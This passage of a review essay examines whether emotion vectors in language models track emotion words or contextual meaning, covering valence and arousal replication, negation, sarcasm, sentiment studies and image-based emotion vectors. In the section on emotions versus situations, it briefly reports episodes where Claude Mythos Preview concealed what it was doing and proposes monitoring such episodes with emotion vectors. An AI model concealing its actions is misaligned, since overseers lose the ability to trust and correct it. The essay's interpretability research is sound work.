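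The increase also doesn't have to reflect contextual meaning, since the layers might only improve on the word associations. If the correlation still rose to about 0.72 when the words in the stories were shuffled, word order would not explain the increase.

### Why arousal does not count as replicated

Hollowell does not classify arousal as replicated, even though 0.67 is almost exactly the figure for Claude. The study required each scale to be stable across different sets of emotions and across different depths, and arousal was stable across neither.

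When Hollowell repeated the principal component analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and its median correlation with that component fell to 0.43. The correlation also changed sign several times in the earlier layers (−0.28 at layer 10, 0.44 at layer 16, −0.41 at layer 26) and became reliably positive only from layer 27. Valence neither moved off its component nor changed sign in this way.

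The second and third components at layer 31 account for similar amounts of variation (13.4% and 11.6%), so a small change can swap or mix them. At layer 26, the second component alone had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal, but the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. When Hollowell fitted the components to only the 45 rated emotions in the follow-up, arousal moved to the third component in all six models, with correlations of 0.67–0.77. The models evidently represent arousal, but not always along the second component. In the smallest base model, moving from layer 17 to 18 raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.66.

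This also weakens the claim that arousal is nearly absent from the embeddings. Hollowell writes that "the network has to build arousal for itself", but the 0.18 comes from the second component alone. If arousal is spread over several components at layer 26, it could be spread out in the embeddings too. The cleaning step with neutral dialogues also lowered the embedding figure. Without that step, arousal started at 0.28 in the embeddings and rose to 0.62.

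Even so, the correlation in the embeddings was higher for valence (0.48–0.51) than for arousal (0.13–0.18) in all six models, and the difference held with two other sets of human ratings. Valence, unlike arousal, is therefore one of the main ways the stories' vocabulary differs between emotions. Hollowell suggests that valence may depend on the words used and arousal on the situation described, but acknowledges that these tests can't settle it.

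### Valence and arousal in isolated words

If valence is mostly lexical and arousal is not, a model's representations of single words should match human ratings of valence much better than ratings of arousal. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They built vectors for 27 emotions from the GoEmotions texts and fitted one direction for valence and one for arousal. They ran 44,728 single words through the model and compared each word's position along the two directions with human ratings. The best correlation was 0.71 for valence (at layer 6) and 0.23 for arousal (layer 7).

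Sun and colleagues explain that arousal depends on situational context, which isolated words can't provide. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human ratings are also of words, and people can evidently judge how arousing a word is without that context. The arousal direction may transfer poorly because Sun and colleagues fitted it to only 27 emotions using whole comments. Hollowell also cites earlier research in which psychologists recovered human ratings of affect from static word vectors, although only valence appeared among the leading components. So words probably carry information about arousal, but in a form that is harder to find.

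Sun and colleagues propose that adding emotion directions to a model's activations changes its behaviour by making words with matching valence or arousal more likely in the output. They call this "lexical mediation".

### Who wrote the stories

The correlation for arousal also depends on which model wrote the stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then ran both sets through both models. The highest valence correlations were between 0.72 and 0.83 whichever model wrote the stories. The highest arousal correlations for the two models were 0.45 and 0.41 on Gemma's stories, but no more than 0.21 on Apertus's.

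Since both models did better on the same set, the difference must come largely from the texts. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of arousal, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, part of the arousal signal might come from associated vocabulary, such as "heart pounding". Hollowell's 0.67 comes from far more stories, written by a third author, Claude, so it doesn't contradict their result.

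Their results by depth look harder to reconcile with Hollowell's. In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, then passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on which stories were used. With the Apertus stories, it had fallen to almost zero by layer 18.

If valence is in the embeddings, the early layers of Apertus may also contain it, but outside the first component. In Hollowell's smaller models, the valence correlation in the embeddings was just 0.03–0.07 before the cleaning step, because the first component captured other differences between the texts. Van der Ben and colleagues cleaned their vectors with 40 neutral texts, compared with Hollowell's 500, which may have left more of those differences. And when the valence correlation collapsed in Gemma-4-E4B, the overall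 arrangement of the emotions hardly changed. A low correlation with one component is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the information.

### Where the vectors fire in ordinary text

The stories are artificial, so Hollowell also recorded where each vector was most active across 47,274 ordinary documents (25.1 million tokens). If the vectors detected emotion words, their strongest activations should mostly have been on those words.

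For 90 of the 171 emotion vectors (52.6%), the single strongest token was a numeral, punctuation, whitespace or a function word such as "the". In 36 of these cases, it was a digit in a placeholder for someone's name in an anonymised chat, for example in a phrase saying that the person "was overjoyed". The model attends only to earlier tokens, so "overjoyed" can't have caused the activation on the name before it.

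Hollowell then took the 20 documents that activated each vector most, 3,420 in all. Only 148 of them (about 4%) contained the vector's own emotion word, and the strongest activation was on that word in only nine of those 148 (6.1%). The first result is arguably more informative, because a detector for the word "guilty" should have ranked documents containing "guilty" at the top.

This is good evidence against simple keyword detection, with some qualifications:

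- The count covers only the vector's own word. A document that activates "joyful" might contain "overjoyed" or "delighted".
- By layer 31, attention may have copied information from an emotion word to a later comma or name. Hollowell cites earlier work showing that models partly summarise sentiment at such positions.
- The vectors do respond to their own words to some extent. The documents for which Hollowell stored every token average about 1,150 tokens, so a randomly chosen token would match a word that appears once less than 0.1% of the time. The actual rate of 6.1% is about 70 times higher.

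The same results are a reason not to infer a vector's meaning from its strongest tokens. Random directions peaked on tokens such as numerals and punctuation 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in the same comparison, so much of the pattern comes from looking at extreme values. Someone who saw only the peaks might conclude that the "desperate" vector detects contractions such as "don't", but the passages that activate the vectors are generally emotional.

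Peaks also hide differences between emotions. Eight of ten joy-related vectors had the same strongest token. For 16 fear-related vectors, the 320 top positions fell on only 72 different tokens, and Hollowell describes the group as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector". One would expect this if the vectors partly encoded the bodily clichés in Claude's stories.

Hollowell offers one more result as evidence that the geometry isn't an artefact of those stories. For each pair of vectors, the correlation between their activations on ordinary text closely matched the cosine between the vectors ($r=0.907$). Part of this is arithmetic, however. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's activations, the correlation between the readings of two vectors $v$ and $w$ is

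$$\frac{v^\top\Sigma w}{\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}\,\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}$$

If the activations varied equally in every direction, this would equal the cosine exactly, whatever $v$ and $w$ represented. Real activations don't, so the two can differ, but projections onto vectors that point almost the same way will still usually rise and fall together on any text. Repeating the comparison after applying the same random rotation to all 171 vectors, which preserves their cosines, would show how much of the 0.907 is related to emotion.

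### When the emotion's name becomes readable

At each layer, Hollowell also recorded where the emotion's own word ranked among the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's output vocabulary. This was possible for the 140 emotions whose name is a single token.

The median rank was about 20,200 at layer 21 and 23,700 at layer 22, then dropped to 5,400 at layer 23. Hollowell had defined "readable" as a rank below 10,000, roughly the top 4% of the vocabulary, so the names became readable at layer 23. The geometry also changed fastest around this point. Stricter thresholds in the follow-up moved the change to layer 29 for the top 1,000 tokens and layer 34 for the top 100.

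In this model, emotions were arranged in a recognisable way long before their names could be read, which fits the modest sense of "pre-verbal". But in the smaller Gemma 2 models, 2B and 9B, the median name was already readable after the first layer. Size may not explain the difference, because Google trained the two smaller models to imitate a larger one and trained the 27B model from scratch. The 27B model's early layers may also encode the names in a form that this method can't read.

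### Emotions or the situations that go with them?

Hollowell also cites Peiris's sceptical argument that the vectors may track situations instead of emotions. The features that matter might be how constrained an agent is, whether anyone is watching and whether the consequences are reversible. Vectors built from 171 emotions would pick up only the part of this structure that correlates with emotion.

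If Peiris is right, finding the same geometry in a second model does little to distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict it. Pleasant and unpleasant situations would produce a valence scale just as pleasant and unpleasant emotions would. Hollowell's embedding baseline adds a third source for that scale, the words Claude uses for those situations and emotions.

Peiris reports no new experiments but proposes measuring emotion vectors in episodes where Claude Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic described these episodes in its report on the model and analysed them with sparse autoencoder features, such as those for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but reported no emotion vector measurements for them. If the emotion vectors' activity changed little while the concealment features were active, the vectors would be missing something important about the situation.

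That would be useful to anyone who wants to monitor models with emotion vectors. But it would be weaker evidence about what the vectors track, since concealing something calmly may involve no emotion to detect. A more direct test would keep the situation fixed and change only how a character feels about it. For example, one character could dread a promotion that another has wanted for years.

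## Same words with a changed meaning, and images with no words

Averaged word vectors can sort many emotional texts correctly, but they can't distinguish two texts that contain exactly the same words. Consider two versions of a surgeon's report:

- "The tumour was benign, not malignant."
- "The tumour was malignant, not benign."

Neither version names an emotion, and both have the same average word vector, so that average gives them the same score along every direction. If the first version scores as happier on a language model's emotion vector, the difference must come from how the model's layers process word order.

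A crude rule could still pass this test. Suppose a model adds up word scores $s$ but gives earlier positions larger weights $a_t$. The first version then scores higher by

$$(a_4-a_6)\,\big(s(\text{benign})-s(\text{malignant})\big)>0$$

But the same rule ranks "not malignant but benign" below "not benign but malignant", because the true diagnosis now comes last. A good test therefore needs both kinds of sentence, with a shared ending such as "the surgeon said" so that researchers can read the activations at the same word.

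As of December 2026, very few experiments seem to have tested emotion representations this way. The closest published ones mostly measure sentiment, and most of them also change some of the words.

### Negation

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a single sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. They derived it from the activations at the adjectives in simple film reviews ("I thought this movie was ..."). One of their five methods used 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, so the direction was initially little more than a measure of word connotation.

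GPT-2 small's representation of sentiment responded to negation. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples, such as "You never fail", and compared the sentiment readings at the negated word after the model's first and tenth layers. The readings for words like "fail" and "doubt" started out negative and became positive. Depending on the method, 78–100% of the readings flipped.

A fixed score for each word can't easily explain this. "Never" and "don't" probably have negative connotations themselves, so adding their scores should have lowered the readings further. But the examples are few, the model is very small, and readings can drift between layers for other reasons. Comparing "fail" with and without a negation at the same layer would be more convincing.

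*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 11, a single direction roughly separates negated statements from their positive counterparts. The paper suggests that the model may store "not Y" as the representation of Y plus a representation $n$ of "not". For an emotion vector $v$, that would give

$$v\cdot(h_Y+n)=v\cdot h_Y+v\cdot n$$

Negation would then shift the reading by the same amount for every Y. If it made "happy" read as less happy, it would make "sad" read as less happy too. The paper acknowledges that addition alone can't explain how models understand negation. The late layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 must also do more than add, since negation brought the readings for different emotions close to zero.

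### Who feels what

Another task in Tigges and colleagues' study comes closer to a same-words test, although they didn't present it as one. In a short story, John loves parties and Mark hates them. Both get invited to a gala, and the model has to continue "John feels very". If the men swap preferences, the story contains the same words, but the right continuation changes from "excited" to "nervous". Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model they found that could do the task.

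They then used activation patching to find where the model keeps this information. Replacing the activations at the phrases that state the preferences reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 38%, and replacing only those at the commas that follow reduced it by 37%. When 22 tokens of irrelevant text followed each preference, the punctuation mattered slightly more than the phrases.

The same pattern appeared in real film reviews. Pythia 2.8B started at 100% accuracy because Tigges and colleagues kept only reviews the model had classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token cut accuracy to 62%, and removing it only at the commas cut accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions changed almost nothing.

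Attention could have just copied the connotation of "hates" to the next comma. But in the party story, the model also has to match each preference to the right person, which an average over the whole text can't do. Hollowell's emotion vectors for Gemma 2 27B also often peak on punctuation, but so do random directions.

### Sarcasm

The most direct test of irony comes from robotics. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-H2A*, used a language model's activations to control a robot's facial expressions. To check that the readings followed context, they built 200 sets of three short texts from a sarcasm dataset. Each text has a sentence of context followed by a quotation:

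| Version | Context | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | Bad | Positive |
| Sincere | Good | The same positive words |
| Literal | Bad | Negative |

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the valence reading at the end of the text was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version than for the sincere one, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the main positive word in the quotation, such as "well", it was 0.22 lower. In Llama 3.2 3B, the differences were 0.20 at the end of the text and 0.16 at the positive word.

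The reading for a word therefore depends on what came before it. This rules out a fixed score for each word at its own position, but it doesn't show that the models recognised sarcasm. The contexts use different words, so attention could carry negative emotional information from the words of a bad context forward to "well".

The way Liu and colleagues built their valence direction makes this more likely. They averaged the output vectors of 50 pleasant words and subtracted the average for 50 unpleasant ones. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's output vector by the final activation. If $\ell_w$ is the score for word $w$, the reading is, apart from scaling,

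$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{pleasant}}\ell_w-\frac{1}{50}\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{unpleasant}}\ell_w$$

It measures whether the model predicts pleasant or unpleasant words next. After bad news, unpleasant words are more likely whether or not the speaker is being sarcastic.

Liu and colleagues also point out that the sarcastic and literal versions had similar readings, with a difference below 0.15 in 81.5% of the sets. That threshold is not much smaller than the effect they wanted to detect. A fourth version, with a good context and a negative quotation, would allow a better test. If the reading $V$ just adds a contribution from the context to one from the quotation, then

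$$V(\text{good},\text{positive})-V(\text{bad},\text{positive})=V(\text{good},\text{negative})-V(\text{bad},\text{negative})$$

A clear violation would show that the context changes how the model interprets the quotation.

### Studies that keep the topic or event but change the words

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested three small models on 100 sets of prompts, each with a good, a bad and a neutral version. In one set, the good version was "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today", and the bad version replaced "accepted" with "rejected". In 69–85% of the sets, the models were more likely to continue with positive words after the good version than after the neutral one, and less likely to after the bad version. Venkatesh concludes that the models respond to valence and not just to the topic.

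That conclusion is reasonable, but the key word changes with the valence, so a word list would pass the test too. In activation patching, bad news appeared to have its largest effect in the early layers (14–27% of the way through) and good news in later ones (53–66%). Venkatesh acknowledges that words like "rejected" may simply be easy to recognise. The early peak might also be an artefact, because Venkatesh defined the peak as the layer with the "maximum" change in the valence score. Bad news should lower that score, so if the changes were compared with their signs included, the maximum would be the layer where the patch had the least effect.

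One of Venkatesh's prompts, about a biopsy that "came back positive", suggests a better test. The result is bad news, although "positive" is usually a pleasant word. Changing "positive" to "negative" makes the news better for a biopsy but worse for a performance review. A sum of word scores would move in the same direction both times, as it would in the comparison of Tylenol doses with walking steps.

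In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept the event fixed instead. They took 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and wrote each with a good and a bad outcome in four tones and for four audiences. They ran the resulting 3,536 texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 7–8 billion parameters.

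In each model, the average difference between good and bad outcomes pointed in almost the same direction for every tone and audience (median cosine 0.95–0.98). But this shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference. The rest contained information about tone and audience. When Du and colleagues added tone directions to Llama's activations, GPT-4o picked the steered output as closer to the target tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of the steered outputs kept the right sentiment.

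So a single sentiment direction misses most of what changes when the same event turns out badly. But this extra structure may not come from context. The formal version of the bad outcome uses the phrase "inadequately communicated" and the casual one uses "confusing message", so averaged word vectors could also contain both the shared direction and the differences in tone. Computing those averages for the same texts would show how much remains for context to explain.

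### Emotion directions from Reddit comments

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested whether emotion directions also carry sentiment. They built directions for eight emotions from 7,417 GoEmotions comments in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They then trained probes to classify other texts as positive or negative, using only the eight emotion scores:

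| Probe input | Tweets, 0.5B | Tweets, 3B | Film reviews, 0.5B | Film reviews, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion directions | 88.7% | 90.7% | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Random directions | 53.1% | 54.2% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| All activations | 91.7% | 93.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% |

The emotion directions came within about 3 points of the full activations on tweets but fell 7–12 points short on film reviews. The reviews may rely more on negation and contrast, which the directions may capture poorly, or the tweets may be more like the Reddit comments. Khan and colleagues didn't test negated or ironic texts separately. They also averaged the activations over all tokens, so the word embeddings contribute directly to the scores.

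Removing the emotion directions from the activations lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 points, compared with less than 1 point for the same number of random directions. But this also changed the activations much more than removing random directions did. When Khan and colleagues matched the size of the change, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than the random change in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.7 and 0.6 points, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

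The matched comparison probably understates the effect, because it removes only part of the emotion signal. The squared size of the change is proportional to the square of the fraction removed. In the smaller model, full removal changed 4.66% of the activations' squared length, and random removal changed 0.77%. To match the random removal, Khan and colleagues could remove only about $\sqrt{0.77/4.66}\approx 41\%$ of the emotion component in that model, and about 21% in the larger one. The results show that the models are sensitive to these directions, but not whether the directions carry context or word associations.

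### From text to images

A photograph of a face contains no emotion words. Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, turn a picture into a series of vectors that pass through the same layers as the vectors for words. Researchers can therefore build emotion vectors from pictures and compare them with vectors built from stories.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (September 2026), Xing, Liu and colleagues studied anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models of about 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3). They used three sets of generated stories, two collections of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), generated portraits and generated scenes. They built the vectors in much the same way as in the Claude study, averaging over the image positions for pictures.

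The image vectors picked out the right emotions in new photographs. Of the 50 AffectNet images that best matched the happiness vector, 84–92% showed happy faces, depending on the model. For the anger vector, 38–60% showed angry faces. Choosing images at random would give about 12.5%.

Text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15–0.31. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably not accidental. Xing and colleagues also tested whether the emotions had similar relationships to each other in text and images. They found the rotation that best aligned the text and image vectors for five emotions, applied it to the sixth, and repeated this for each emotion:

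| Images | Cosine for the held-out emotion | Comparisons that clearly beat shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, generated portraits and generated scenes | 0.29–0.53 | 27 of 27 |
| RAF-DB | 0.08–0.21 | 4 of 9 |

Each emotion's vector is measured relative to the average of all six, so the sixth emotion isn't completely new to this test. The comparison with shuffled labels is therefore more informative than the cosine itself.

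The results depend heavily on the pictures used. They were weak on the RAF-DB collection, where the disgust vector mostly retrieved happy and neutral faces. Changing the source of the stories or pictures altered the relationships between the emotions more than changing the model did.

### Steering an image with a vector from text

Xing and colleagues then gave models an image of a face, asked "How does this person feel?", and added emotion vectors at the image positions. In Qwen3-VL, adding the image vector for an emotion raised the log-probability of that emotion's word by an average of 4.96, which multiplies the probability by about 140, and lowered the log-probability of the other emotions by an average of 1.43. Vectors from stories had similar effects, despite their low cosine similarity to the image vectors, while random vectors of the same length did almost nothing. Steering with the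 image vectors changed the predicted emotion for 47% of the RAF-DB faces but the predicted gender for only 2%, so it didn't disrupt the model's processing of faces in general.

This is good evidence that the models can use a direction learned from text when they interpret a picture. However, the test measures the probability of words such as "angry", and the story vectors promote emotion words when projected onto the vocabulary. Adding a story vector could therefore make "angry" a more likely answer without changing how the model interprets the face. The steered models also described facial features that fitted the new emotion, such as wide eyes for fear, but the emotion word they had just produced might have led to those descriptions.

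The vectors also transferred between models. Ministral-3's vectors initially had almost no overlap with Qwen3-VL's. Xing and colleagues then aligned the two models using 3,000 ordinary photographs with no emotion labels. After alignment, the average cosine similarity between the two models' AffectNet vectors rose to 0.47, and Ministral-3's vectors could steer Qwen3-VL.

### Captions and visual keywords

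These results rule out the simplest emotion-word account, at least for these models, because a detector that needs the word "sad" in its input can't respond to a photograph. The models could still rely on word associations, though, because they learned to connect pictures with text, including captions. A picture of a crying woman might activate a model's representation of "tears", which then activates sadness just as the word "tears" would in a story. Text and image vectors would then correspond even if both mainly tracked associated vocabulary. Agreement between models doesn't rule this out, since they all learned from pictures paired with text.

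The words the image vectors promote seem to support this account. At layer 18, Qwen3-VL's vector for anger promoted Chinese words for "suit" and "father and son", which presumably reflect who appears in the angry photographs. By layer 24, it promoted words such as "brutal". In all three models, the layer 24 vectors for sadness promoted words for tears and crying, and those for happiness promoted words for smiling. But this method can only return words, so the vectors would look verbal whatever they represented.

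Faces also have an equivalent of keywords. A smile is about as direct a sign of happiness as the word "happy", and the AffectNet pictures are close crops that show almost nothing of the situation. Recognising a smile doesn't require understanding why someone is smiling. The generated scenes are more like Keeman's kitchen table, but their prompts named the emotion ("Atmosphere: fear", for example), so the image generator may have used conventional cues such as darkness.

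Researchers could test the caption account with a baseline like the one Barenholtz used for stories. They would have a model describe each picture without emotion words, average the description's word vectors, and compare that average with the image vectors. They could also look for the same arrangement of emotions in a vision model trained only on pictures. To test for contextual meaning, they could show the same tearful face at a wedding and at a graveside. A tear detector would respond the same way to both, while a representation of the situation should distinguish joy from grief.
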